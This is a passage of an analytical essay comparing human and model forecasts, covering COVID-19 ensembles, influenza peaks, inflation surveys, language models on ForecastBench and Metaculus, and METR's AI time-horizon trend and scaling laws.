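Bosse and colleagues recalculated the German and Polish Hub ensemble with different combinations of their own forecasts added. In the table, a figure below 1 means the addition improved the ensemble.

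| Added to the Hub's median ensemble | Effect on cases | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and renewal model | Better at every horizon, 0.90 at two weeks | Better only at one week, 1.01 at two weeks, 1.05 at four |
| Crowd alone | Better at every horizon | Mostly worse |
| Renewal model alone | Worse at longer horizons, 1.02 at three weeks, 1.06 at four | Mostly worse |
| Convolution model alone | Made no case forecasts | Better at every horizon |

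The results for cases favour the idea that people contributed something the models lacked. Up to three weeks ahead, adding both the crowd and the renewal model to the Hub ensemble worked at least as well as adding either one alone, so the renewal model seems to have helped when the crowd was also present. The Hub ensemble already had enough members to get most of the benefit of averaging, so having more members probably doesn't by itself explain a 10% improvement.

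The convolution model improved the death forecasts even though it scored worse than the ensemble it joined. This is possible because a new forecast's effect on a median depends mainly on whether it falls above or below the median, and barely on how far away it is. Suppose five models forecast 400, 450, 500, 550 and 600 deaths, a sixth forecasts 100, and 475 people die. The sixth forecast is far too low, but it moves the median from 500 to 475, which is exactly right. It moves the mean from 500 to 433, further from the outcome. Bosse and colleagues suggest that something similar happened, because adding the convolution model to a mean ensemble had mixed and mostly slightly negative effects.

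The convolution model's benefit also grew with the horizon. If the model had helped mainly by using reported cases as a leading indicator, its benefit should have shrunk, because cases already reported are less useful for predicting deaths four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The model had a strong tendency to forecast too few deaths, so it may have helped partly by lowering an ensemble forecast that was too high in the weeks that mattered most.

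In the United States, McAndrew and colleagues combined forecasts from individual people and individual models and compared the result with a models-only ensemble. The simplest version, which gave every forecaster equal weight and kept only those who had answered every question, reduced the average WIS for cases by about 2,800. Other versions weighted forecasters by past accuracy and filled in missing forecasts statistically, and the best of these reduced it by about 8,600. For deaths, most versions made no difference or did slightly worse.

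The simple version is better evidence, despite its smaller gain. The researchers tried two strategies for missing forecasts and five statistical methods with each, so the best of the ten combinations would look good partly by luck. They call the whole study hypothesis-generating.

In both places, the experiments that combined the crowd with models improved forecasts of cases but not of deaths, although the American head-to-head comparison showed no clear split. These experiments are the most consistent evidence for the two-part explanation, but two small experiments are still weak support. The crowd could also have failed to improve the death forecasts because they were already good.

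### People forecast Rt and a model forecasts deaths

If people are better at anticipating changes in transmission and models are better at delays and ratios, it makes sense to divide the work between them. Bosse and colleagues tried this in the UK. They used the renewal equation to convert each participant's Rt forecast into a case forecast, and a convolution model to convert that into a death forecast.

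The table shows the WIS two weeks ahead, relative to the European Hub ensemble, for this method, the participants' direct forecasts, and an ensemble that pooled both.

| | Cases, log scale | Cases, natural scale | Deaths, log scale | Deaths, natural scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct forecasts | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Rt forecasts | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.10 |
| Both pooled | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

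For cases, the Rt method did slightly better than direct forecasting on the log scale. It did clearly worse on the natural scale because its forecasts were too high around the July peak. Most people who used both methods got similar scores from each. Better forecasters tended to improve when they switched to Rt, and weaker ones tended to get worse, but the numbers were very small. Participants could preview the resulting cases, so some may have adjusted Rt until the cases looked right, which would amount to forecasting cases directly.

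The method failed for deaths, with 50% intervals that contained 15% of outcomes and 90% intervals that contained 46%. Most people who used both methods forecast deaths less accurately through Rt than directly, so the problem was probably the conversion from Rt to deaths rather than their judgement about the epidemic.

The software estimated its fixed fatality ratio from the previous four weeks and applied it to the next four. Participants couldn't change the ratio or preview the resulting deaths, so they couldn't notice that it was out of date. The death forecasts were too high until the end of July and too low in August, so a single correction would not have fixed them.

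The software also made a crude assumption about how Rt changes over time. Participants gave a separate distribution for each week, and the software matched values by rank, so the highest value in one week was followed by the highest in the next. If someone thought Rt would be between 0.8 and 1.2 every week, the simulated epidemics had an Rt that stayed high or stayed low. None started high and ended low, although that is what happens when a government steps in to stop a surge. Bosse and colleagues think this probably made the forecasts worse.

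This experiment limits but does not refute the leading-indicator explanation. Calculating deaths from cases gave worse results than asking the same people for deaths directly, because the calculation also needs a good fatality ratio. Pooling the two methods still gave the best log-scale scores for both cases and deaths, so even the poor death forecasts contained some useful information.

Bosse and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, in which people's direct case forecasts are fed into the model for deaths. McAndrew and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement because people have limited time. Organisers could ask them for cases, where their judgement seems to help most, and use a model to calculate the deaths. The UK results suggest that forecasters should at least be able to see the calculated deaths and correct the ratio.

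### Peaks in influenza admissions

For the American flu season of 2023–24, McAndrew and colleagues asked people on Metaculus to forecast the peak instead of the coming weeks. Twenty-five people made 696 forecasts of when weekly hospital admissions would peak in each of ten states and how high. The researchers then added these forecasts to an epidemic model and compared it with a control, the same model fitted only to reported admissions.

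The control gives each possible epidemic curve a probability based on its prior plausibility and how well it matches the admissions so far. The combined model multiplies this by the probability density that the crowd gave to the curve's peak. Suppose the control gives a 50% probability to each of two curves, one peaking at 2,000 admissions and the other at 20,000. If the crowd considers the lower peak nine times as likely, the combined model gives that curve a probability of 90%.

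The extra information mattered because early admissions are a poor guide to how many people can still catch the flu. The control often set that number very high and forecast explosive growth, but the crowd's forecasts of the peak ruled out most of those curves. The combined model therefore forecast weekly admissions better than the control more than four weeks ahead. Near the peak, it did worse than the control one to four weeks ahead because it sometimes missed growth that was explosive.

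The table shows how well the combined model and the crowd alone forecast the peak itself. McAndrew and colleagues report the ratio of scores minus one. The table gives the ratio without subtracting one, so a figure below 1 means the forecast scored better than the control, as elsewhere.

| | Four weeks before the peak | At the peak | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of peak, combined model | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
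| Height of peak, crowd alone | 0.06 | 0.15 | 5.26 |
| Week of peak, combined model | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Week of peak, crowd alone | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Four weeks before the peak, the crowd alone did about as well as the combined model, so most of the gain evidently came from the crowd. The crowd tended to predict a later and higher peak than occurred, but in most states its 95% intervals included the true value as early as ten weeks before the peak. Four weeks after the peak, the crowd's forecasts of its height were much worse than the control's, presumably because the control used data that by then included the peak.

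The results fit the idea that people help predict turning points while a model is better at following recent data. But the ratio of 0.03 mainly reflects how badly the control predicted the height of the peak. The control had no data on how high flu admissions rose in earlier seasons, which any forecaster could look up. A model with those figures might have ruled out the same implausible curves without human predictions, but the study did not include one.

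## Judgement against models outside epidemics

In the epidemic studies, people seemed to help most when they knew something relevant that the modellers had left out. Inflation offers another test of that idea, because economists have long compared surveys of people's expectations with model forecasts. Since at least 2023, researchers have also compared people with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These differ from the other models because they can use the news, as people do.

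### Inflation

*Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2006) compared surveys with three kinds of model for forecasting US inflation. Time-series models extrapolated from past inflation. Phillips-curve regressions added measures of economic activity, since prices tend to rise faster when the economy is near capacity. Term-structure models inferred future inflation from the interest rates on bonds of different maturities. The surveys gave the most accurate forecasts, and the term-structure models did relatively poorly.

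*Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, Or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (2006), a short summary of the paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the combined answers of ordinary households in the Michigan Survey of Consumers were more accurate than all three kinds of model. Two surveys of economists, the Livingston survey and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, were more accurate still.

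A survey combines many people's answers, so averaging could explain part of its lead. But Ang and colleagues tried several ways of combining forecasts and found little evidence that any of them improved on the survey alone. For COVID-19 cases in Germany and Poland, by contrast, an ensemble of models and people did better than the models alone.

Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, tested a larger set of methods and again found that surveys beat models, often by a wide margin. They also found that a simple forecast did about as well as the surveys by drawing a smooth path between just two survey numbers, the estimate of inflation in the current quarter and the long-run forecast. Suppose forecasters put inflation at 5% this quarter and expect 2% in the long run. If the path closes half of the remaining gap each quarter, it gives 3.5%, 2.75% and about 2.4% for the next three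 quarters.

Since this path does about as well as the forecasters' own figures for the quarters in between, most of their advantage must come from the two ends. At the near end, forecasters can watch petrol prices and monthly reports during the quarter, while a model fitted to past quarters starts from an older number because official figures arrive after the quarter is over. At the far end, people may know that the central bank has a 2% target, while a model fitted to decades of higher inflation may forecast a return to the old average. The result doesn't show how much of the surveys' lead comes from each end.

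The method resembles the UK experiment in which people forecast Rt and software calculated the rest. The formula made inflation forecasts only slightly less accurate, whereas the UK software's fixed fatality ratio spoiled its forecasts of deaths.

Inflation surveys can't show whether people beat mechanistic models, because the models in these tests were mostly statistical. Professional forecasters also run their own models before answering a survey, so these comparisons, like those in the epidemic studies, don't isolate human judgement.

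### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model is a statistical model by the definitions used for epidemics, since it learns patterns from text. But unlike most of the epidemic models, it can take into account a newspaper report that schools will close on Monday.

The standard bots that Metaculus runs in its own tournaments show the basic procedure. A program searches the internet for news about the question and puts what it finds into a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt also contains questions about how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model ends its response with a probability. The program typically repeats the process five times and submits a combination of the results.

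Companies have built more elaborate systems on top of the same models. Cassi AI's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, discards old or irrelevant material and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Because a system like this combines several forecasts, it is fairer to compare it with a group of people than with an individual.

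### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the main comparison between language models and superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark and asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data.

A program generates the "dataset questions" from public data series using a template. For example, one question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Other questions use economic statistics, share prices or Wikipedia. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

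The "market questions" come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and from prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability. They cover many topics, including elections, and forecasters give one probability for each question. The two types of question count equally in the overall score.

In the first round, in July 2024, Karger and colleagues gave 200 questions to superforecasters and to members of the public. The superforecasters' median forecast was clearly more accurate than the best language model's. The leading models were only about as accurate as the median forecast of people with little or no forecasting experience.

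The models then improved quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed that its own system, of the same name, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark.

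### The claim of parity in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar claim in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions. The Institute considered the market result more significant because market questions often need judgement about one-off events.

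Statistically indistinguishable forecasters may still differ in accuracy, because a test on a limited number of questions can easily miss a real difference. In the Institute's test of equal accuracy, the p-value for Cassi was 0.41, so a gap as large as the observed one would be common if the two were equally good. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these results rules out equality, and the Institute says its results fit parity better than a win for AI.

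Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised several objections in *Not So Fast*. The main one is that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer systems and the superforecasters haven't answered any of the same questions.

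The company also says that the superforecasters worked under poor conditions, answering many questions in a short time, largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts the average at around eight people per question, compared with at least 16 in the company's basic commercial service, where forecasters can also revise their answers. The company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals, so a well-organised team would probably have scored better than the 2024 median. The Institute's claim about the measured human baseline could be right even if the best human teams are still ahead.

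Good Judgment also disputes how much judgement the market questions require. The Institute's examples include whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Anyone can estimate the probability of either from past statistics, much as they would for a dataset question.

The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Institute had already listed the old baseline among its caveats. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

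### Copying the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a model can get a decent score by repeating that price. The Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. The original scoring rules also favoured copying, because they graded forecasts on open questions by how close they were to the platform's latest crowd forecast.

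To see how much copying is worth, one needs the formula for the market score. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis posted on a forecasting forum, works it out from the benchmark's code:

$$\text{Index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{(B-M)+C}\right)$$

B is the forecaster's average Brier score. M is the average Brier score of the market price on the same questions, taken on the day the forecasts were due. C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, about 0.077 in August 2026. Subtracting M lets the Institute compare forecasters who answered different questions by measuring each against the market. The rest of the formula converts the result to a scale on which 100 is perfect.

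On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so B − M is −0.017. Adding C gives 0.060, which corresponds to an index of 75.6. The table compares this with other scores from August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
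| Copying the older price shown to forecasters | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

ForecastBench's own models depended almost entirely on the market price for their accuracy. They did little better without it than always answering 50%, which scores 50, and even when they were given the price, they would have done better by copying it.

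Cassi's score is well above what copying the supplied price would earn, so copying that price can't explain it. Cassi's system could still have found a more recent price, or the price of the same event on a busier market. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Cassi and the superforecasters probably both improved on the market price, but not by much. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market on the due date, and none was significantly better after he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters are significantly better than the market only if tested separately, which Dominus defends on the grounds that both had been singled out before he ran the analysis.

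Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is much less certain. Before conversion to the index, the gap is 0.0047 in Brier score. If the superforecasters had said 90% instead of 60% on two of their 57 questions, and both events had happened, their average score would have improved by 0.0053, enough to put them ahead.

The index also moves when nobody's forecasts change. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because C rose as more questions resolved. Comparing a score published in April with one published in August would therefore be wrong.

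Two other papers from the summer of 2026 rate language models lower. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting company Vaticinus, examined 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that leading models added almost no information beyond a busy market's price, while the superforecasters added far more. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast from a group of language models had about twice the market's Brier score.

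*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* also explains why an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues could find that a group of models forecast about as well as a group of people. Much like the models, the people in that study were generalists who each answered once without seeing the others' forecasts. Traders in a market choose the questions they know about, risk money on them and react to news and to each other. Both results can be right, because a market is much harder to beat than a one-off survey.

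Forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions show the difference between matching a market and improving on it. According to Good Judgment's summary, the Financial Times tested an AI system on decisions since November 2024 and found that it did as well as the market, but its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market probability was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90% at one point.

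Good Judgment presents this as a sign of better judgement, but a forecast of 100% beats a market at 92% whenever the event happens, which is 92% of the time if the market's probability was right. The company says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on Fed decisions, which would be stronger evidence if an independent evaluator confirmed it.

### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus has avoided the problem of an old baseline by asking people and bots the same questions at nearly the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answered 99 of the bots' questions. They had three days for each question and could talk to each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten bots that scored best on other questions, to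 avoid choosing bots that were merely lucky on the shared ones.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave it 80%, the bots would score −20 for giving it about 65% and −1.25 for giving it 79%. The table includes the next season's result, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

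| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.94 |

The professionals' large lead of 2025 had almost disappeared by spring 2026. This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench offers, because both sides answered the same questions. The professionals could still have an advantage, since at the low end of the spring interval, the bots would give 76% where the professionals give 80%.

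Individual professionals remained harder for the bots to beat than their team. Nine of the ten outscored every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. The bots therefore gained more from being combined, whereas in the American COVID-19 surveys people gained more than models. The professionals perhaps gained less because they could read each other's forecasts and so may have shared more of their errors.

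An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, for the first time in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Humans took the top two places the previous season. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a few thousand dollars on his bot.

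A single cup is weak evidence about skill, because the best of several hundred entrants is always partly lucky. The cup also gives more points to entrants who are close to the answer for longer. This rewards frequent updating, which is easy for a bot. The human entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters available.

Developers also point to their trading profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes one who said his AI had turned $35 into about $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such stories come from the winners, and nobody has counted the bots that lost money. The post also suggests that bots profit partly from speed, since they can search hundreds of markets for mistakes while a person studies one. Speed helps a trader, but it doesn't mean the bot would forecast better than the person if both had a week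 to think.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the models are now close.

### Conditions that recur across fields

Access to current information seems to matter more than whether a person or a program makes the forecast. Inflation surveys did well partly because respondents knew about the current quarter, and some COVID-19 forecasters may have known about a coming lockdown. Software that can search the news removes much of people's advantage. They keep it where the useful information isn't written down, such as what an official told them in conversation.

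Plentiful data and quick feedback help computer forecasts. Language models caught up on dataset questions before market questions. Good Judgment says that even before AI, nobody would have hired superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because meteorological models do that. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey report in which many forecasters expect AI to do well on weather, sports and finance but to struggle with geopolitics, where data are sparse. Hatch points out that nobody has run a direct contest on such cases.

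Football has more data than geopolitics, but it also has a strong betting market. The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* reports interim scores from a project at Trinity College Dublin. Measured against the betting odds, AI agents averaged −158 points and people averaged −725. The human figure is an average over individuals, not a combined crowd forecast, so the gap may be better evidence about casual participants than about crowds. Neither group was beating the odds, which already include statistical models, team news and other people's bets.

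Combining forecasts helps only if the individual forecasts are good enough. In the Metaculus tournament of summer 2026, the ten best bots did about as well as the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12. Adding weak forecasters can pull a median away from the truth if they tend to make the same mistake.

A tie between people and machines can also mean that both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, think that trained people are already near that limit on geopolitical events, and that AI will not meaningfully outperform them. If they are right, the bots' scores should level off around the professionals' rather than rise well above them. The bots have only just caught up, so the results so far can't show which will happen.

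Almost all of this evidence concerns forecasts a few months ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and the ForecastBench questions that have resolved mostly have the shortest horizons. ForecastBench also asks for forecasts ten years ahead, but the first of those will not resolve until 2034.

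## What counts as a model in forecasts of AI capabilities

In the epidemic studies, it was easy to tell which forecasts came from a mechanistic model, because epidemiologists agree on the form of the renewal equation and can estimate its quantities from data. AI forecasters have no comparable equation. Their models range from a line fitted to past results to a simulation of a whole research programme, so a comparison between people and models means little unless we know which kind of model was used.

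| Method | Inputs | Output | Causal content | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Past results and release dates | A future time horizon | None | The doubling time stays constant |
| Scaling laws | Planned computing power and earlier models' scores | A benchmark score | Some, since more computing power does improve models | Computing power and capability stay linked in the same way |
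| Causal simulation | Computing power, researchers, and how much AI speeds up research | Dates when AI could take over research work | The most | The strength of the feedback from AI to research |

### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend AI forecasters extend most often comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the AI typically finishes several times faster than a human would.

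METR first needs a human time for each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. An AI model then tries each task several times, and METR (2026) fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

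Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. Each AI model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With an h of 320 minutes and a β of 0.6, a model has a 40% chance on a task twice that long and an 80% chance on a task of about 32 minutes.

To get a doubling time, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. If H₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time, the forecast for t days ahead is

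$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Over a year, an 89-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by 17, while a 196-day one multiplies it by less than four. The forecaster can't choose between them from the data alone, because the choice depends on whether she thinks progress sped up permanently in 2024.

METR fits an exponential because it matched the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. These are sound reasons for describing past growth with an exponential, but they don't include a cause that would keep the growth going, so the exponential is a statistical model by the definitions used for epidemics.

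### Testing the trend on Claude Opus 4.6

METR published those doubling times on 29 January 2026, one week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The best model in its table was Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending each trend from that date and horizon by 73 days gives a forecast for Opus 4.6, and extending it by 283 days gives one for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September.

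| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February | Forecast for 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7.8 hours | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours | 48 hours |
| Measured | | 12 hours | About a work week |

Opus 4.6 was measured at 11 hours 59 minutes, so all three forecasts were too low, and the one that assumed the fastest growth came closest. The increase between the two Opus models corresponds to a doubling about every 62 days. Forecasts that start from GPT-5.2, which held the record between the two at about six hours, are similar.

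The measurements are too uncertain for this to be a strong test. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which just includes the 719 minutes measured for its successor. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. All three forecasts fall inside that range.

Between the two measurements, METR also corrected a mistake in its software. Until 3 March 2026, the software added a penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20%. The estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 was made before the correction, and the estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6 includes it. If the correction would have lowered the Opus 4.5 estimate by the full 20%, the fastest trend would have predicted only 7.5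 hours, and the forecast error would have been larger.

The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so an AI company could have trained on them. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the horizons of most other models change by only 5% to 10%. The drop comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems that Opus 4.6 solved nearly every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores look legitimate. On the private tasks alone, the slowest trend would probably have given the best forecast.

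### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Its suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more and none would take over 30 hours. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures from which to locate its limit, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

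Opus 4.6 was already close to that point. Like other models, it sometimes fails at tasks that take a person a minute or two. The fitted curve can't easily account for such failures, so it becomes shallower, and its 50% point moves further out. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better.

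In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the task suite still had plenty of room at a success rate of 80% or 95%. He is right that 50% is a low bar for dependable work. But the 80% horizon also depends on the curve fitted to the results, and METR found that other reasonable curves could double it. METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

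Errors in the human times also affect the results. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

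Such errors affect the doubling time less. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without becoming steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several treatments of the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an 89-day doubling time, that shift would move the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about three and a half months.

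But new tasks can change the slope. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from data how difficulty for AI changes with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming that each doubling of time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so a trend line that includes those years combines two different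 relationships between task length and difficulty.

### Newer measurements and real research work

METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the forecast from the trend since 2024 was 20% too high over nine months, and the forecast from the trend since 2019 was too low by almost a factor of three. This supports the faster trend more strongly than the Opus 4.6 result did, because the two forecasts are much further apart, but the work-week figure is second-hand and comes from a different set of tasks.

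Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. In one task, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had already begun to rely on a few demanding tasks of this kind. It used five to assess Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026), including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to rate.

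In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that most of METR's tasks are unlike real work because they can be scored automatically, they involve no other people or AI agents, and mistakes have minor consequences. METR acknowledges all of this and has found that AI does worse on messier tasks. A forecaster could still use the trend if messiness lowered every model's horizon by the same factor, because the doubling time would not change.

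Data from AI companies provide a partial check on benchmark-based estimates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. METR had expected some gap because its human testers lack context on the tasks, and an expert on the project might be up to ten times faster. A constant gap of 33 times would push a forecast date back by five doublings, or about 15 months at 89 days per doubling. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be more serious.

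Whether it is growing depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of its own research tasks that AI agents completed without help. Drawing METR's type of curve through the two figures for each month gives rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
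| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. So Naam can be right about reliable work even though agents made rapid progress on harder tasks. But two figures a month is very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the range those figures cover. Researchers may also have started giving their agents different kinds of tasks during those seven months.

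### From computing power to a benchmark score

A scaling law relates the resources that go into training a model to how well it performs. In its simplest form, it says that a language model's error in predicting text falls with the computing power used to train it:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

L is the error, C is the computing power, and E is the part of the error that no amount of training would remove. A and α come from fitting the equation to models of different sizes. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing power removes about 11% of the avoidable error.

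Researchers can test this relationship by training otherwise similar models with different amounts of computing power, so the equation has better causal support than a trend over time. But the equation doesn't explain why extra computing power helps, and AI forecasters can't tell from a smaller error in predicting text whether the model can repair software. They therefore often work in two steps.

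The first step is to use computing power to predict a general measure of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks. The second is to use that measure to predict the score on one benchmark. Scores can't exceed 100%, so this step uses an S-shaped curve, in which the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%.

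For example, suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points to an index, and that past models fit this curve:

| Index | 140 | 145 | 150 | 155 | 160 | 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

If the best model today has an index of 145 and the next will use ten times the computing power, the forecast is an index of 155 and a score of 73%. If the tenfold increase adds only 5 points to the index, the score will be 50%. Near the top of the curve, the same 5-point error in the index would change the score by only a few percentage points. A forecast can therefore look accurate just because scores are already close to the benchmark's maximum.

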